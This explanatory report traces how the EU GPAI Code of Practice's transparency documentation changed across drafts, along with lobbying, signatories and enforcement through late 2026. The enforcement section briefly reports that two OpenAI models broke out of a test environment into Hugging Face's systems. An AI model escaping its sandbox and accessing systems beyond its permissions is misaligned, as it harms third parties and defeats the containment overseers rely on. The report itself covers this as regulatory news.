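The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had two transparency measures, one on documentation for regulators and one on documentation for downstream providers. Both relied on a table with a short paragraph on each item in the Act's annexes. An appendix listed ten elements of an acceptable use policy, such as how the provider monitors use and when it suspends users. Below the table, the drafters asked participants, who had two weeks to reply, how the Code should "provide greater detail".

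The second draft came out five weeks after the first and was much more detailed. By then Oliver and colleagues had received 354 responses. They now wanted providers to identify their web crawlers, say who operated them, and describe how the crawlers treated robots.txt files, which websites use to tell crawlers what to leave alone. Providers would also have had to break down their data by source and name any AI model that had generated synthetic data. If outside firms managed the people who created or labeled data, providers would have had to name each firm and say how many workers it used and where. The energy section covered the owner and location of the hardware, the mix of energy sources and the estimated emissions.

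Most of these details were for regulators only, but downstream providers would have received the exact number of parameters. The final chapter gives them only a range.

Oliver and colleagues warned that all this was provisional. They had spent the short time between drafts mainly on clarifications, and said an item might be unchanged only because they had not reached it yet. The drafters may therefore not have expected to keep everything they proposed in the December lists.

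### The Form appears

The third draft, of 11 March 2025, replaced the table with the Form. Oliver and Bommasani, in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, presented it as a user-friendly way to record everything in one place. The Form recommended word counts and numbers of significant figures, and it separated national authorities from the AI Office; the two had shared a column in the table. The published copy had a button, not yet working, to produce a version with only the entries meant for downstream providers. The draft also added a duty to publish contact details.

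Many of the December items were gone, including crawlers, the breakdown of data by source, labelling firms, the hardware's location and emissions. A provider could link to its acceptable use policy or state that it had none, instead of meeting ten criteria for the policy.

This draft limited the test results item to models with systemic risk. This cut is harder to explain than the others, because the first two drafts based the item on Article 53(1)(a), which also covers models without systemic risk. The Form has had no entry for test results since this draft.

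The drafts also help to date the similarities between the Form and the Index. In the December draft, the sample task for measuring inference was to generate 1,000 words. The March draft introduced the 100,000 tokens and the Nvidia A100s, which the Index had used since 2023. The Index may have taken hardware time from the Code, since the December draft already included it and the Index team began designing its 2025 indicators in January. The December draft also covered emissions and the employers and locations of data workers, all of which the Index had scored. Someone involved in the drafting evidently wanted them in the Code, but the drafts don't show who.

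### From the third draft to the final text

Several of the last changes made the chapter easier to comply with. The third draft required a provider to prepare a single document, under a prescribed title, containing everything in the Form. The final chapter lets the provider use the Form or keep the same information in another format. The 10-year retention period now starts at market release, which cuts the total from 15 years to 10 for a model that stays on the market for five years. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice*, the European consumer organisation BEUC had given the longer period as its example of an improvement.

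The third draft had one exact entry each for the amount of training data, the computation and the length of training. In the final Form, each has a second, coarser entry for national authorities. Providers no longer have to say which of their products supplied user data. If a model builds on another company's model, the provider names that model but doesn't have to attach or link to its documentation.

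Other changes were stricter. The March draft required signatories to do everything "in a timely manner". The final chapter replaced this with the 14-day limit for downstream providers and deadlines that the AI Office sets for its own requests. The Form also recommends 400 words on the training process, up from 200, although this entry now also covers the model's parameters, which previously had a separate entry.

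The limit on what the AI Office may request is less clear. The third draft allowed it to request only items "strictly necessary" for its tasks, while Measure 1.2 of the final chapter requires only that they be "necessary". But Oliver and Bommasani left "strictly necessary" in their introductory note and in the Form's instructions, so a provider could argue that the stricter test still applies to items on the Form. That argument would probably fail, because the AI Office's power to request information comes from the Act, and a voluntary code can't narrow it.

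The last section of the March Form was for models with systemic risk. It covered evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), adaptations such as fine-tuning, and the architecture of the surrounding system. These items moved to the Safety and Security Chapter, which made the Form shorter, but providers of those models still had to document the items.

### Industry's objections

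Few of the industry's public objections were mainly about transparency. Trade groups usually mentioned it alongside copyright or external risk assessments, so it is hard to tell how much they objected to the documentation requirements themselves. When they addressed transparency specifically, they complained about trade secrets, paperwork and requirements that went beyond the Act.

Warnings about trade secrets began before the first draft. SIIA, an American software trade association, supported model cards (short standard descriptions of a model) but warned that rigid rules could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the AI Office to set different levels of disclosure for different audiences. The final chapter does this, but the Act's annexes already had separate lists for regulators and downstream providers, so the drafters could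 have made this choice without the think tank's suggestion.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2024) asked in its comments on the first draft that the Code avoid "overly burdensome transparency requirements". The second draft had far more transparency requirements. CCIA Europe (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, said the second draft would jeopardise trade secrets and confidential information, and asked for more time to comment.

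Some companies wanted the drafters to delete the description of how a model's architecture departs from standard practice and the information on each stage of training. They also objected to disclosing exact parameter counts and details of training infrastructure and energy use, which they considered disproportionate and a security risk.

The third draft partly met these requests. It limited the question about unusual architecture to models with systemic risk, reduced the account of training to a general description of the main stages, and removed the questions about the hardware's owner and location. Lobbying could explain these cuts, as could a decision to stay closer to the Act's annexes, which don't mention emissions or the location of hardware. Exact parameter counts and the energy used for training stayed in the Form.

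Reactions to the third draft were mixed. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper, welcomed the "stronger alignment of the Transparency Section with the AI Act" but criticised other parts of the Code. The German internet industry association eco called the new model card, apparently meaning the Form, a notable improvement. CCIA Europe told Euronews (2025) that the copyright and transparency obligations "would threaten trade secrets". In the same article, DOT Europe, another lobby group, said that some provisions still went beyond the Act. A post on CCIA's blog, Project DISCO, made the same complaint about the draft as a whole.

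Oliver and Bommasani answered the worry about trade secrets in their introductory notes to the third draft and the final chapter, where they pointed to the limits on requests and the recipients' duty of confidentiality. The Form was their answer to the complaint about paperwork. They did not explain why they had removed particular items.

On the day of publication, BSA (2025) welcomed "better protections of trade secrets" and said the drafters had partially addressed some of its concerns. This comes closest to public evidence that industry's comments had an effect, but BSA was describing the whole Code. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) still called the burden disproportionate. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said that the text had improved but that it was still concerned about "requirements that expose trade secrets".

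### The complaint that disclosure was shrinking

Other participants thought the drafters were giving up too much. Two days after the third draft came out, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) called its transparency commitments "severely diminished". Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, was worried about the smaller companies that build on them. It said that downstream providers would no longer learn the composition of the training data, which they need to check whether a model was trained on the material they test it on. It also objected that only regulators would see the energy figures, certain evaluations, and the measures taken against personal or prohibited data.

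The third draft cut a lot, as Hugging Face said, but the December draft had already reserved information about energy, test results and the handling of personal data for regulators. The bigger change in March was that the draft dropped some items for everyone, including regulators. In the final chapter, downstream providers still learn where the training data came from, but not its subjects, regions or languages.

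The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the working group on transparency, complained that the third draft required providers to disclose only "contact details" and left everything meaningful optional. This is correct for disclosure to the public, though regulators and downstream providers would get much more. It is also unfair to single out the third draft, since the first two didn't require providers to publish even contact details. CAIDP wanted the drafters to replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to". They didn't do so for public disclosure, which all four versions merely encourage signatories to consider, in almost the same words.

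The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, commented in three rounds. In the first two, ODI asked for the legal name of any organisation that labels data, a clearer account of what counts as a "general description", and machine-readable documentation. The December draft included the names of labelling firms, but the March draft dropped them. The final Form still asks for general descriptions, though with examples and word counts, and the Commission distributes it as a Word document.

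After the Code was published, ODI's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* called for mandatory public documentation and warned that the open text boxes would let companies write very little. It also welcomed what it saw as added detail on data labelling and synthetic data, although most of that wording was already in the March draft. ODI reports that some organisations, including Hugging Face, responded to the Code by publishing documentation in the EU's format.

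### The providers' workshops

Providers had more direct access to the chairs than anyone else, with dedicated workshops in every drafting round. Other participants mostly met the chairs in four plenary sessions, where few of them could speak. In March 2025 the chairs also planned workshops for civil society and for downstream companies, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). BEUC was grateful for the civil society workshop on 24 March, but ODI criticised the final round for concentrating on model providers and said this might have weakened the standard.

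In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, several providers jointly thanked the chairs and vice-chairs for considering their concerns about the first draft, and acknowledged that the second clarified some points. The paper was marked confidential but is now in the German parliament's lobby register.

Peukert has defended the arrangement. He points out that Article 56 invites providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society and others "may support the process". Providers, he argues, are also the only companies that the obligations bind and that can sign, and they know best how the technology works. He also says the chairs were free to meet anyone else who asked.

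These are good reasons to consult providers closely, but less convincing reasons to give downstream companies so much less time. Much of the Transparency Chapter exists to inform those companies, and they know better than a model's maker what information they need. Being free to ask for a meeting also helps a company with a Brussels office more than it helps a small charity. The Transparency Chapter seems to have no equivalent of Peukert's meeting log, so outsiders can't check how evenly Oliver and Bommasani divided their time.

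### Who signed

Twenty-six companies signed the Code at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Peukert thinks the final text must already have reflected the limits of what the main parties would accept, because the signing and the official approval took only three weeks. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether any of those limits concerned transparency.

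xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, on the grounds that the requirements stifle innovation, as ODI reports.

The European Commission named 28 full signatories in April 2026 but only 21 by September. Eight organisations had gone and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. The Commission's page gives no reason for the departures, and none of the eight is a major model developer. xAI was still listed for one chapter, and Meta was still absent. The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

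### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

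The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August. Accounts of what the requests covered differ slightly. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, lists safety, security and copyright. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes one set of requests on safety and another on copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a summary of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties.

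Documentation may well have been among the subjects, but no one has publicly confirmed that the AI Office has asked any company for a completed Form. Officials have since spoken mostly about safety. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the two companies volunteered documents after the summer's incidents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

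No fine seems to have followed by early December 2026, and there is no sign yet of a formal review of the Code. Reviews are expected at least every two years, so the first would be due no later than summer 2027.
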